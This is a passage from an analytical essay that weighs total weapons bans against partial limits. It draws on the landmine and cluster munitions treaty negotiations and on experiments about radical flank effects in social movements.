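It had reasons to think *r* was small too. Most munitions made before 1980 were near the end of their shelf life, so armies would soon have to retire them anyway. It called the figure of 85 to 90 per cent "at best a guesstimate", since nobody knew the size of the Russian, Chinese or Indian stocks. Its most serious charge was that the protocol would legally approve the newer munitions and so make armies more willing to use them. "Something bad is not better than nothing," it told the delegates. If the charge was right, *r* would be negative, and even a very small ban would do more good than the limits.

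One delegation tried to get round this objection by proposing to delete the word "use" from several articles, according to the United Nations record. The protocol would then have regulated only other matters for states unable to join the ban. This would have avoided approving any use of the weapon, but it would also have left armies free to use their newer munitions as before.

Limits may also fail in wartime, when they matter most. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) found that rules allowing submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others collapsed in war, while complete bans with clear lines mostly did better. Their historical review for the Center for a New American Security, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, also found that complicated rules worked best between two parties in peacetime, as in the Soviet-American missile treaties. Scharre and Lamberth also cite the legal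 scholar Rebecca Crootof's view that a ban is hard to call successful if the states that make or use the weapon don't join. Some analysts, particularly those who study autonomous weapons, conclude that whether to seek a ban or limits depends on the technology.

### Which quantities the record can supply

The historical cases provide the most evidence about *c*, because members of the two bans report what they destroy. CSIS's *Do weapons prohibitions work?* reports that by about 2018, members of the Mine Ban Treaty had destroyed more than 53 million mines, and those of the cluster munitions convention had destroyed 97 per cent of their stockpiles. These figures overstate *c* to the extent that governments would have scrapped the weapons anyway.

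The share *p* is harder to estimate. CSIS estimated that states outside the Mine Ban Treaty might still hold 50 million mines, which suggests that members had owned about half of the total. For cluster munitions, the American estimate of the members' share is only 10 to 15 per cent. Both figures measure stockpiles, not injuries, and an army with a small stockpile can do most of the harm if it is the one at war.

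Historians can estimate *s* by comparing what outsiders did before and after a ban, although outsiders may have had other reasons to change. The 1996 mine rules are the best source for *r*, but most states that follow them have also joined the ban, so it is hard to tell which treaty changed their conduct. The 2011 draft never took effect, so its *r* is a guess.

No single case can give a numerical value for *q*, because each negotiation either succeeds or fails, but drafts and votes can show which governments refused a weaker text.

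## Do extreme demands make moderate ones more acceptable?

In the 1960s, many people believed that militant Black groups in the United States did more harm than good to the civil rights movement. The sociologist Herbert Haines tested this belief by examining the income that organisations received from outside sources, including churches, labour unions, foundations, companies and the government, as Morgan explains in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990), a review of Haines's book. His 1984 article on the subject covered 1957 to 1970. According to Chenoweth and Schock (2017), Haines and others argued that moderate organisations gained support and funding after Black Power ideology emerged and riots broke out in the cities.

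Scholars call the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics its radical flank. If Haines was right, a group that demands a total ban could help a separate group that asks only for limits. A different argument is that a single campaign can open with a high demand to leave itself room to settle.

Donations are good evidence in that donors had to act on their opinions. But other events of the 1960s may also have drawn money to the moderates. The moderates' success can also come first, since groups sometimes turn radical because the moderates are already winning attention. Chenoweth and Schock studied nonviolent mass campaigns that had armed groups alongside them, and found that the armed groups had no significant effect on the outcome.

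The civil rights case is also hard to apply to arms control because the funding figures cannot show whether donors responded to Black Power's new agenda or to the new pressure from the riots. The campaigners against landmines wrote reports and lobbied governments, and only their demand was extreme. Whether a demand counts as extreme also depends on the audience. Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* treats a group as radical when outsiders see its objectives, rhetoric or tactics as less legitimate. On that definition, the demand for a landmine ban became less radical each time another government endorsed it.

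### Radical tactics and radical demands

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes two online experiments, one on animal rights (1,116 people) and one on climate change (1,656 people). Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics independently, which gave four versions. The second group was always the same peaceful, moderate one.

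In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals and using animal products. It either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

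Participants then rated the moderate group. Their average support for it was as follows:

| What the first group did | Animal rights (out of 7) | Climate (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical demands had no significant effect on support for moderates in either the animal rights experiment or the climate experiment. They made people identify more with the moderates in the animal rights experiment, but not in the climate experiment. Radical tactics did increase support for the moderates, but only by about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. In the animal rights experiment, support averaged 5.25 when the other group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it was peaceful. In the climate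 experiment, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3.

A demand for a total ban is an agenda, so this result seems to count against the idea that it helps moderates, though the evidence is not firm. The most relevant comparison is between the first two rows of the table, because arms control campaigners are peaceful. In those rows, the radical demand went with gains of 0.22 points out of 7 and 1.8 points out of 100. A rough calculation from the means and standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size, suggests that chance could easily have produced both gains, but the experiments do not rule out a small benefit.

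The experiments also varied tactics more strongly than demands. Participants rated the radical tactics 3.3 points more radical than the peaceful ones on a seven-point scale, but the radical demand only 2.3 points more radical than the moderate one. The climate experiment had a similar gap. Still, people clearly noticed the demand to end all use of animals, the closest these experiments came to a total ban. It reduced support for the group that made it by about 1.9 points, twice as much as radical tactics did, and on average barely raised support for the moderates.

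That harm to the radicals fits earlier work. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest made people identify less with the movement. Simpson and colleagues also asked about the wider cause, such as whether participants meant to eat less meat. Radical tactics did not change those answers in the animal rights experiment, and did not reduce support for climate policies in the climate experiment. So they made the moderates more popular without making the moderates' policies more popular.

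### Why the results differ

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran two experiments before they saw those results. They defined radical groups by methods rather than demands, so their findings apply only indirectly to total bans. Participants read an invented newspaper article about two protest groups. In one version both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in the third the main group was peaceful and the smaller one violent.

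The British experiment had 485 participants and concerned a university that had cut back on green food at its events. The violent group harassed people who showed no interest in its petition, and a security guard was hurt at its demonstration. Average support for the peaceful group was 4.12 out of 7 when it was paired with the violent group and 3.36 when it was paired with another peaceful one. The difference of 0.50 standard deviations is more than three times what Simpson and colleagues found. The contrast did not significantly reduce support for the violent group.

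The American experiment had 455 participants and concerned a movement to ban fracking in a county. The peaceful group gained only 0.16 standard deviations in support, which was not statistically significant. Support for the violent group was 0.54 standard deviations lower than for an identically described group in a wholly violent movement.

Dasch and colleagues suggest that the way the articles described the two groups' history may explain the difference. The American article said that the groups had once been a single movement and had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared past. Readers may have been slower to credit moderates who had recently belonged to the same movement as the rioters. Almost all the British participants also sympathised with environmental causes, with only 6.8 per cent at or below the middle of the scale. In the American experiment, the peaceful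 group's gain was statistically significant among sympathetic readers but not among hostile ones, although the difference between the two gains was not significant.

A simpler explanation is that the American sample was too small to confirm a small effect. Its estimate of 0.16 is close to the 0.14 in the larger experiments, so the British figure is the outlier. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found a negligible gain of 0.03. Kane chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.50, so the replication is evidence against an effect that large but would usually miss one of 0.14.

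The largest experiment found no evidence that extreme protest helps a more moderate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a survey of a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes a study by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian and 511 British participants, in which disruptive protest reduced support for the activists but did not hurt the wider cause. The French result deserves more weight because its sample was much larger.

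Moderates may need to disown radicals to benefit from them. In *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, a moderate climate group gained from the presence of radicals when it distanced itself from them, but not when it endorsed their actions. If the same is true of radical demands, a coalition united behind a weapons ban has no moderate group to offer as the reasonable alternative, and can create one only by splitting.

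Even where the effect appears, it may not last. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, researchers classified 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments about two climate groups, the moderate Fridays for Future and the more radical Last Generation. When coverage of Last Generation's protests rose, support for Fridays for Future rose briefly in news articles and in comments on left-leaning sites, and fell in right-leaning comments. Neither pattern held over longer periods. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, concluded that radicals can strengthen or weaken moderates and are more likely to weaken them when they use violence. Many of the reviewed studies found that moderate demands seemed more reasonable beside radical ones, so the null result for demands in Simpson and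 colleagues' experiments should not be treated as conclusive.

There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI, although AI campaigners disagree about whether calls for a ban help milder proposals. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) comes closest, with a survey that measured support for slowing AI development separately from support for banning AI smarter than humans and the data centres large enough to train it. The answers can show whether the same people support both, but not whether one demand affects support for the other. To test that, researchers would have to show the ban proposal to a random half of the participants before asking everyone about slower development.

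### When the same person asks twice

Bargaining research offers a separate reason to start high. In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of juvenile delinquents to the zoo for two hours, and about 17 per cent agreed. They asked other students first to do two hours a week of unpaid counselling for at least two years. Everyone refused, but 50 per cent then agreed to the zoo trip. When the researchers only described the counselling request before asking about the zoo, 25 per cent agreed to the trip. Psychologists call following a refused large request with a smaller one the door-in-the-face technique.

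The groups had only 24 people each, but Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment directly in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021) and found that people agreed about as often as they had 45 years earlier. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, lists this as the only replication so far and records it as successful.

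Cialdini proposed that when the person asking appears to make a concession, people feel obliged to make one in return. In a second experiment, a different person made the smaller request, and the advantage of starting with a larger one disappeared. If this carries over to treaties, the technique helps only a campaign that visibly retreats from its first demand, which the landmine campaigners did not do. It would not help an unrelated group that had wanted limits from the start.

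The technique is also much better at getting people to agree to a request than at getting them to hand over money, according to a review by Feeley and colleagues reported by Medical Xpress (2012). In arms control, signing a treaty is a promise, while destroying a stockpile is closer to handing over the money.

### From survey answers to treaties

All the radical flank experiments measured what members of the public said about protest groups. Simpson and colleagues defend this by citing research in which protesters win public support and politicians then respond, but they acknowledge that movements can also press governments directly. Landmine campaigners did a great deal of that, and experiments on public opinion cannot capture it.

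Diplomats may also react to demands quite differently from survey participants. Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics mattered more than demands because outsiders trust what a group has done more than what it says about itself. But reading demands closely is part of a diplomat's job. In Geneva, diplomats argued over single words in the text on autonomous weapons, so they would hardly miss the contrast between a ban and limits. Nor does that contrast remove their security concerns, since a government that fears its neighbour's army needs mines just as much after someone proposes a stricter treaty.

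Haines's study, the oldest evidence, is closer to official decisions than the experiments are because it counted money that foundations and governments actually gave. Chenoweth and Schock also cite a study of the Texas women's movement, in which moderates publicly distanced themselves from radicals and so found openings to appeal to political elites. Other causes could explain either result, and the Texas result also depended on a moderate faction willing to stand apart. By 1997 the ICBL and the ICRC both wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines, so there were few moderate campaigners left for a radical flank to help.

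## Landmines: a total ban agreed outside the consensus forum

When the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) began in 1992, it had little reason to expect a treaty. As late as 1994, every government still regarded landmines as legal weapons, according to *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford 2000). Military experts told the ICRC that they could hardly imagine operations without anti-personnel mines, and that governments would accept a ban only if their armed forces did. The experts thought armies would probably accept restrictions on undetectable mines and on mines that did not disable themselves.

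According to that advice, the sensible demand was for limits on landmines. Governments agreed to limits in 1996, but many of them signed a treaty banning them the following year.

### The strictest rules that consensus allowed

In 1993 France called for a conference to review the CCW's mine rules, according to Casey-Maslen (2010). The talks ended on 3 May 1996. Global Policy Forum reports that countries that made sophisticated mines wanted to restrict cheap ones, while countries that relied on cheap mines wanted to restrict sophisticated ones. The first group mostly won, and the new rules, known as Amended Protocol II, favoured mines that destroy or disable themselves.

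The United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) requires an army to fence and guard any field of long-lived mines and to clear it before leaving. These duties lapse if enemy action drives the army out and makes them impossible, so a defeated army may lawfully leave a live minefield behind. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves. According to Global Policy Forum, this must work for 90 per cent of them within 30 days, so up to one in ten could survive the first month. These mines must also have a second safeguard, such as a battery that runs down. China, Pakistan and Russia, which relied on simpler mines, won the right to delay some of the requirements for nine years.

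The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 14th Meeting* (1996) shows that even supporters of the protocol made only modest claims for it at the closing session. The American delegate called it a significant advance but regretted that it gave states no way to investigate violations. The ICRC's observer called the limits on use "woefully inadequate". He complained that, for the first time, a humanitarian treaty allowed armies to keep using an indiscriminate weapon and implicitly promoted new models of it.

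People thought these were the strictest rules possible because any CCW member could block stricter ones. The Vatican's observer said the results were as much as states could agree on at the time, and the delegate of Belarus called them a "fragile balance of interests". The ICBL's speaker replied that the ban movement had overtaken the convention. Campaigners had brought the conference 2.5 million signatures for an immediate ban. Austria's delegate counted more than 40 states in favour of one and Cambodia's counted more than 30, so the early figures were imprecise. But dozens of governments wanted to go further, and the CCW gave them no way to do it.

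### A deadline and a new forum

That spring the ICBL had persuaded governments that favoured a ban to meet as a group in Geneva. According to *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (Williams, 1999), the first meetings felt tentative, and some campaigners feared that governments would take over the effort to weaken it. At the third meeting, on the day the review conference ended, Canada offered to host a larger one in October.

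Fifty governments came to Ottawa as full participants and 24 as observers, expecting to agree on a declaration and a list of next steps. In the closing speech, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The campaigners cheered. But even the governments that truly wanted a ban were "horrified", Jody Williams recalled in her Nobel lecture, which RFK Human Rights' *Protection from landmines and non-violence* reproduces. The governments had just publicly declared their support for a ban, so they could hardly refuse to negotiate one.

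The negotiations that followed became known as the Ottawa Process. A core group of governments, including Austria, Canada, Mexico, Norway and South Africa, steered them. Austria had brought a draft treaty to Ottawa, and in November it sent the draft to governments around the world. In December the UN General Assembly voted by 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to conclude a ban as soon as possible, according to Maslen and Herby. Fewer governments were willing to commit themselves:

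| Date | What governments did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | Supported a ban as the Geneva conference ended | more than 40 |
| October 1996 | Publicly supported a worldwide ban at the time of the Ottawa meeting | about 50 |
| June 1997 | Signed the Brussels Declaration for a comprehensive ban | 97 of the 156 present |
| September 1997 | Took part in the Oslo conference with a vote | about 90 |
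| December 1997 | Signed the treaty | 121 |

The October figure seems to come from the list of full participants in Ottawa. That list included the United States and Iran, which did not sign the treaty, so some of the support in 1996 was weak. The later figures are better evidence because each step committed governments to more. When the Oslo conference ended, estimates of how many states would sign ranged from 70 to just over 100, and the final number was higher than all of them.

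The deadline made it hard for governments to stall, and the rules of the Oslo conference removed the veto. The voting states, all declared supporters of a ban, started from Austria's draft, which had no exception for any army. Leklem reports in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty* that any change to the draft needed a two-thirds majority. With 90 voting states, an exception needed 60 votes, and 31 states could block it. African states made up about a third of the conference, and some of them, such as Angola and Mozambique, were among the most heavily mined countries. Velin reports that the group stuck together, which gave it the kind of blocking power that opponents of a ban had held in Geneva.

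### What the United States asked for

In May 1996 the Clinton administration said it would eventually pursue a global ban. Until then, it would keep self-destructing mines for use anywhere and every kind of mine for use in Korea. *Influence and Outcome*, a study of how officials arrived at this policy, judges that the policy changed essentially nothing. In January 1997 the administration decided to seek a ban only in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that includes Russia and China and works by consensus. Its members could not agree even to begin negotiations. On 18 August, two weeks before the Oslo conference opened, Washington announced that it would join the Ottawa Process. To get a vote there it had to support a comprehensive ban, but it then asked for exceptions.

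The first exemption the American delegation proposed was for Korea. It would have covered activities in support of a United Nations command where that command had concluded an armistice, wording written with Korea in mind. President Clinton argued that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Koreans only 27 miles from Seoul, and that no civilians lived where the mines lay. Human Rights Watch answered that the American military's own archives suggested the mines were not essential to Korea's defence.

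Whoever was right about Korea, delegates had reason to refuse an exception. Supporters of the ban feared that it would encourage other governments to ask for their own. Another state did propose letting any country use mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security", and the other participants firmly rejected the idea. They would have found that much harder after making an exception for a superpower.

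The Americans' second request concerned packs that scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. The anti-personnel mines stop enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-tank ones. The draft already allowed anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with an anti-tank mine, if they were attached to the mine or placed under it. The Americans wanted to add devices "near" the mine, which would have exempted three of their weapons from the ban. One negotiator told Velin this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

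Clinton complained that the treaty banned American anti-tank systems while explicitly permitting those of other countries. His complaint had some merit, since the ICRC had warned in May 1996 that anti-handling devices on scattered anti-tank mines could be as dangerous to civilians as anti-personnel mines. But under the American wording, any army could have kept its anti-personnel mines legal by laying them beside anti-tank mines. Fairness mattered too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*, analysts thought the drafters were reluctant to exempt an expensive weapon made mainly in the United States while forbidding poor countries the cheap mines they could make themselves. The countries with expensive mines had won that argument in Geneva the year before.

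When the Korea exception failed, the Americans dropped it and asked instead to defer parts of the treaty for nine years, until 2006. According to the White House's *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea* (1997), officials aimed to have alternatives ready in Korea by then. Of the American requests, this one may have come closest to success. Delegates considered a transition period that any state could use, and Japan wanted one as well. Maslen and Herby report that the United States did not think the provision went far enough to let it join early, and the conference dropped it. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton to discuss giving up every American demand except a long deferral. The ICBL and the governments most committed to the ban denounced the idea.

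The United States also wanted a right to leave the treaty if it was attacked. Several governments thought members should have no right to withdraw, because a state at war might use it just when the ban mattered most.

On 16 September the conference suspended its session for 24 hours at American request, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* (1997). The Americans still could not find a two-thirds majority and withdrew rather than lose a vote. The remaining delegations agreed on the text at noon the next day. The long debates over Korea and the transition period suggest that the participants did not "summarily reject" the American proposals, as the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, claimed. The United States probably hurt its chances by presenting its demands as a package, since Australia, Germany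 and Spain were willing to support some of them.

The American refusal to join left the treaty without its most powerful potential member, but American policy still changed. On the day the others agreed on the text, Clinton ordered the Pentagon to develop alternatives so that, by 2003, American forces could stop using even self-destructing mines everywhere except Korea. Sixteen months earlier, the administration had insisted on using those mines wherever it saw fit. The United States missed the 2003 date, so the order is evidence that the demand for a total ban changed what the government felt it had to promise, but only weak evidence about what its army would do.

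### Where the ban's supporters gave way

The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* quotes Axworthy as saying that the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation, and that the treaty had "no exceptions and no loopholes". The second remark is an exaggeration, because the ban's supporters compromised on which weapons to cover, how to check compliance and how quickly states had to act.

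The treaty left anti-vehicle mines legal, along with the anti-handling devices that protect them. Some of these devices are so sensitive that a passer-by could set them off. At Britain's suggestion, the conference defined an anti-handling device as one that goes off when someone tampers with a mine or "otherwise intentionally" disturbs it. Several governments took this to mean that a mine that explodes at an unintentional touch counts as an anti-personnel mine and is therefore illegal. The ICBL still listed these devices among its concerns about the treaty, along with the mines that states could keep for training and the lack of rules directly binding rebel groups.

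Verification divided the ban's supporters more than any other subject. Germany wanted something close to the inspections in disarmament treaties, while Mexico at first opposed any verification. The ICRC advised governments not to let the question stand in the way of the ban. The rules in the final treaty are mild. Each member reports on its own mines within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and then every year. If another member suspects a violation, it can ask for an explanation, which is due within 28 days. A majority of members can then send a fact-finding mission, which must give 72 hours' notice and can stay for up to 14 days. One senior diplomat objected that no such system could track a weapon that is easy to make, hide and smuggle. But Germany and Mexico had agreed on a single text, and neither left the talks or proposed a rival treaty.

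Deadlines were looser in the final treaty than in Austria's first draft. The first draft gave states one year to destroy their stockpiles, the second gave them three and the treaty gives them four. The first draft also gave them five years to clear mines, with a possible two-year extension. The treaty gives them ten, and a country that cannot finish may ask the other members for up to ten more years, as many times as it needs. A fixed deadline would have forced the most heavily mined countries to either stay out of the treaty or break it. As many as 3 million mines might have remained in Mozambique, for example, where clearance teams had removed only 30,000 in five years. At that rate the job would have taken about 500 years.

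The rules on withdrawal were another compromise. Austria's first draft would have let a state leave on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Mexico proposed that no withdrawal should take effect during an armed conflict. Article 20 of the treaty lets a state leave for any reason on six months' notice, provided it gives all the other members and the UN Security Council a full explanation. It also includes Mexico's wartime rule, so a government that expects to need mines has to withdraw before the fighting starts, as several states that felt threatened have since done.

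The supporters became stricter about the ban itself during the negotiations. Austria's first draft included the disputed word "primarily" in its definition of an anti-personnel mine. Governments were about evenly split over the word at a meeting in Vienna in February 1997. Austria removed it the next month, and American attempts to reopen the definition in Oslo failed. The compromises allowed members more time, lighter checks and related weapons, but none let a member use an anti-personnel mine in war.

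### Why governments moved

South Africa's position changed within days. *South Africa refuses to support landmine ban* (Pearce, 1996) reported on 26 April 1996 that the government had again refused to back an outright ban, against the wishes of parliament's foreign affairs committee. The government wanted armies to keep self-destructing mines. A week later, its delegate in Geneva said it supported an international prohibition and had suspended its army's use of the mines. The following year a South African ambassador, Jacob Selebi, chaired the Oslo conference.

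In April 1996 Britain endorsed a total ban and promised to destroy nearly half its anti-personnel mines, but kept the rest for exceptional circumstances. In May 1997 the new Labour government banned anti-personnel mines, as the party had long promised. The decisions of South Africa and Britain are strong evidence because both countries had mines to give up.

Governments were under pressure from Axworthy's deadline as well as from the demand for a ban. The deadline probably brought the treaty about years earlier, and a more cautious foreign minister might have settled for another conference. But it could embarrass governments into signing only because a group of them had already publicly promised to support a ban, and campaigners had helped bring that group together.

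Governments had signed the Brussels Declaration two months before Diana died, so her death explains less about the ban than people often suppose. Her earlier campaigning may have mattered more. The Mail & Guardian quotes Maslen as saying that Diana took a humanitarian view of a subject that people had discussed in military terms. Public grief may have made it harder for governments to weaken the text in Oslo, but the African states had their own reasons to refuse to weaken it.

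Williams cites the end of the Cold War as a critical cause, because people could then think about how wars had actually been fought, and the superpowers no longer dominated diplomacy. Rutherford quotes a Canadian diplomat who said that arms control negotiators also had little else on their agenda. These conditions help to explain why landmines got attention in the 1990s, but not why governments agreed on a ban rather than limits. Delegates negotiated Amended Protocol II after the Cold War too, and it only set limits.

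The weapon's modest military value is a more serious rival explanation. Rutherford thinks campaign groups can shape the agenda for weapons that cause great humanitarian harm and have doubtful military use, and landmines fit both conditions. Not all armies considered mines expendable, as the experts' warning to the ICRC and the American demands show. But most governments could bear the loss, which made the campaigners' task much easier than it would be with a weapon that armies considered decisive.

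The pattern of refusals is also consistent with a security explanation. In September 1997 the Arms Control Association expected India and Pakistan, North and South Korea, and Israel, Egypt and Syria to refuse, along with the United States, Russia and China. But it expected Angola, Bosnia and Croatia, all recently at war, to sign. Rutherford argues that strategic interests can explain which states signed but not how there came to be a ban to sign. That seems right. The demand for a total ban persuaded governments that could do without mines, including some that had recently insisted on keeping them, but had little effect on those that expected to fight across their own borders.

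In *Negotiating Minefields*, Sigal describes infighting within both the campaign and the Clinton administration, and links it to the failure to win an American signature. But no important group of campaigners or governments broke away to promote a weaker treaty.

### What happened to the limits

The Ottawa Process began too late to displace Amended Protocol II, and the demand for a ban may have improved the protocol. Rutherford writes that states strengthened the old rules once campaigners clearly had enough public support to push for a ban. But the nine-year delays suggest that the governments that relied most on simple mines felt little pressure.

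The ban's supporters also continued to support the limits in Amended Protocol II. The protocol needed 20 ratifications to take effect, and by September 1997 it had ten, all from full participants in the Oslo conference, according to Velin's list of countries. The ten included Germany, Ireland, Sweden and Cambodia. Since most of these states were about to give up anti-personnel mines, the limits would soon matter more for others. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States later joined the protocol but stayed out of the ban, so the protocol's rules are the main treaty limits on their use of landmines. The protocol also covers anti-vehicle mines, which the ban does not.

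There is a better case that the ban crowded out a separate agreement in the Conference on Disarmament. France and the United States wanted that forum to negotiate a ban on transferring mines, which Russia and China might have joined. Sources close to Canada told Velin that Ottawa wanted the forum to leave mines alone until the ban treaty was ready. In August 1997 the forum's coordinator on landmines said the forum would wait for the outcome of the Ottawa Process. Selebi told Velin that South Africa would not support anything there that was inconsistent with a total ban.

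This shows that the campaign for a ban delayed the talks, but not that it prevented a treaty. The forum had no agreed text and had failed to start negotiations even when the United States was relying on it. It works by consensus, and its members disagreed about priorities as well as mines. A treaty from the forum would also have added little, because Russia had already suspended exports of some mines in 1994, and Amended Protocol II forbids its members to transfer the mines it prohibits. After December 1997 the forum no longer had to wait for the Ottawa treaty, but it still never concluded an agreement on landmines.

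## Cluster munitions: where the line of the ban was drawn

According to Erickson, the ICBL left cluster munitions out of the landmine campaign because it feared that including them would drive some governments away. Sweden and six other states had proposed outlawing the weapon in 1974, but only thirteen states backed the idea by 1976, and its supporters turned to less ambitious proposals that seemed likelier to succeed. The 1980 CCW contained no rule on cluster munitions. Campaigners won a ban in 2008, and much of the fight was over which weapons it would cover.

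A single cluster munition can scatter hundreds of bomblets, also called submunitions. Petrova writes that they can cover an area the size of a football field, which makes the weapon useful against tank formations and airfields. This wide spread also endangers civilians during the attack, and the 5 to 40 per cent of bomblets that fail to explode remain a danger afterwards, like landmines.

Cluster munitions release so many bomblets that even a low failure rate is dangerous. UNIDIR's *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the ban by John Borrie, who attended the talks, describes a Vietnam War dispenser that let a B-52 bomber carrying two of them drop 77,040 small grenades in one run. A 5 per cent failure rate would have left about 3,850 live grenades on the ground, and a 1 per cent rate about 770. A better fuse reduces that number but not the area the weapon hits.

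### From restrictions to a ban

Human Rights Watch, Handicap International, Landmine Action and other groups launched the Cluster Munition Coalition in November 2003. Most of its leading members did not yet want a total ban. Human Rights Watch had pioneered a narrower demand to get rid of only "inaccurate and unreliable" models. Handicap International called for a worldwide ban in February 2005, and Belgium passed a national ban in May 2006.

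In the summer of 2006, Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon, and Hezbollah used some too. In November the ICRC took up the phrase "inaccurate and unreliable", just as Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada were under growing pressure inside the Cluster Munition Coalition to say "ban" instead. Thirty states had proposed in October that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) negotiate a protocol on the weapon, but its members could not agree to start negotiations at their November conference. Norway then announced its own talks, which became known as the Oslo Process.

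Norway sought a ban on cluster munitions with "unacceptable humanitarian consequences". The word "unacceptable" left room for a partial ban, and delegates from countries that wanted a stricter one asked what harm would be acceptable. The talks began in Oslo in February 2007 and moved through Lima, Vienna and Wellington to Dublin, where 107 governments met in May 2008. As with the landmine talks, governments chose whether to take part, and the United States, Russia and China stayed away.

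About fifteen of the governments that did come, including Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany and Japan, met as the "Like-minded". They wanted exemptions for some munitions, time to phase out others, and legal protection when fighting alongside the United States. A much larger and looser group, mostly African, Latin American and other developing countries, opposed exemptions on principle, which is why UNIDIR's history calls them the "Tee-total" states.

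The campaigners quarrelled over how to treat the reluctant governments, with veterans of the landmine campaign favouring a tougher approach. In Wellington, some campaigners waved placards reading "Shame on you" at delegates from five countries while the coalition's negotiators were trying to win those delegates over. Several of the veterans then accused the coalition's staff of being too friendly with governments. The quarrel faded after the conference went well, and neither faction set up a rival campaign or backed a rival text.

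### Which munitions to exempt

The reluctant governments proposed exempting munitions that held few bomblets, munitions that soldiers fired directly at a target they could see, and munitions whose bomblets destroyed or disabled themselves or had sensors to find a target. Most of these proposals covered weapons the proposing government already had.

A 2007 report had already undermined the best evidence for self-destruct devices. Armies had claimed that the M-85, a modern bomblet with such a device, failed 1 to 2 per cent of the time. The report, by a team that included Colin King, a former British army bomb disposal expert, put the failure rate of the M-85s Israel used in Lebanon at close to 10 per cent.

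Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who ran the talks on the definition, put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted an exemption. His draft covered every munition that releases explosive submunitions, then listed what the term did not mean. He made delegations defend their proposals in open session, in front of King and the campaigners, by asking what harm each weapon would do. He also asked the stricter states what harm they feared from the weapons others wanted to keep. Some states took part without conceding that there should be any exemptions, and MacKay kept reminding the other delegates of their position so that they could keep taking part.

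The final definition covers conventional munitions that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It leaves out munitions that release only flares, smoke or chaff, those designed solely for air defence, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. Under Article 2(2)(c), a munition also falls outside the ban if it passes all five of these tests:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
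- Each one weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each one is designed to detect and engage a single target.
- Each one has an electronic device that makes it destroy itself.
- Each one also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

A self-destruct device alone does not exempt a weapon from the ban. Britain's M-85 and M-73, the Swedish BK-90 and the Spanish MAT-120 were all banned. The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells that each carry two submunitions with sensors, stayed legal. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon also used sensors, but it failed to meet the limits on both the number and weight of submunitions. Its maker argued that it avoided the humanitarian problem.

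The first three tests limit how much ground a weapon covers, and the last two limit what it leaves behind, so each has a humanitarian purpose. But the definition also suited particular countries' arsenals. France wanted the 20-kilogram ceiling to keep its APACHE runway-attack weapon legal. Norway, which had its own interest in keeping weapons like BONUS legal, proposed the weight limits, and the coalition supported them. The Irish team running the conference settled on the four-kilogram lower limit after midnight, hours before presenting the final text. The exact cutoff is arbitrary, since a 4.1-kilogram submunition is not meaningfully more humane than a 3.9-kilogram one, but any numerical limit has this problem.

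Many campaigners had not expected any exemption. Their slogan was "NO exceptions, NO delays and NO loopholes". When the coalition's negotiators reported on the second day that they were content with a narrow exemption, some campaigners accused them of conceding too much. Two of the negotiators, Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, met the critics the next morning and edited the coalition's statement with them. The negotiators had reasoned that if they refused to discuss exemptions, the governments seeking wide ones would write the text. The resulting ban covered nearly every cluster munition that the participating states owned, which was more than the coalition's own experts had hoped for.

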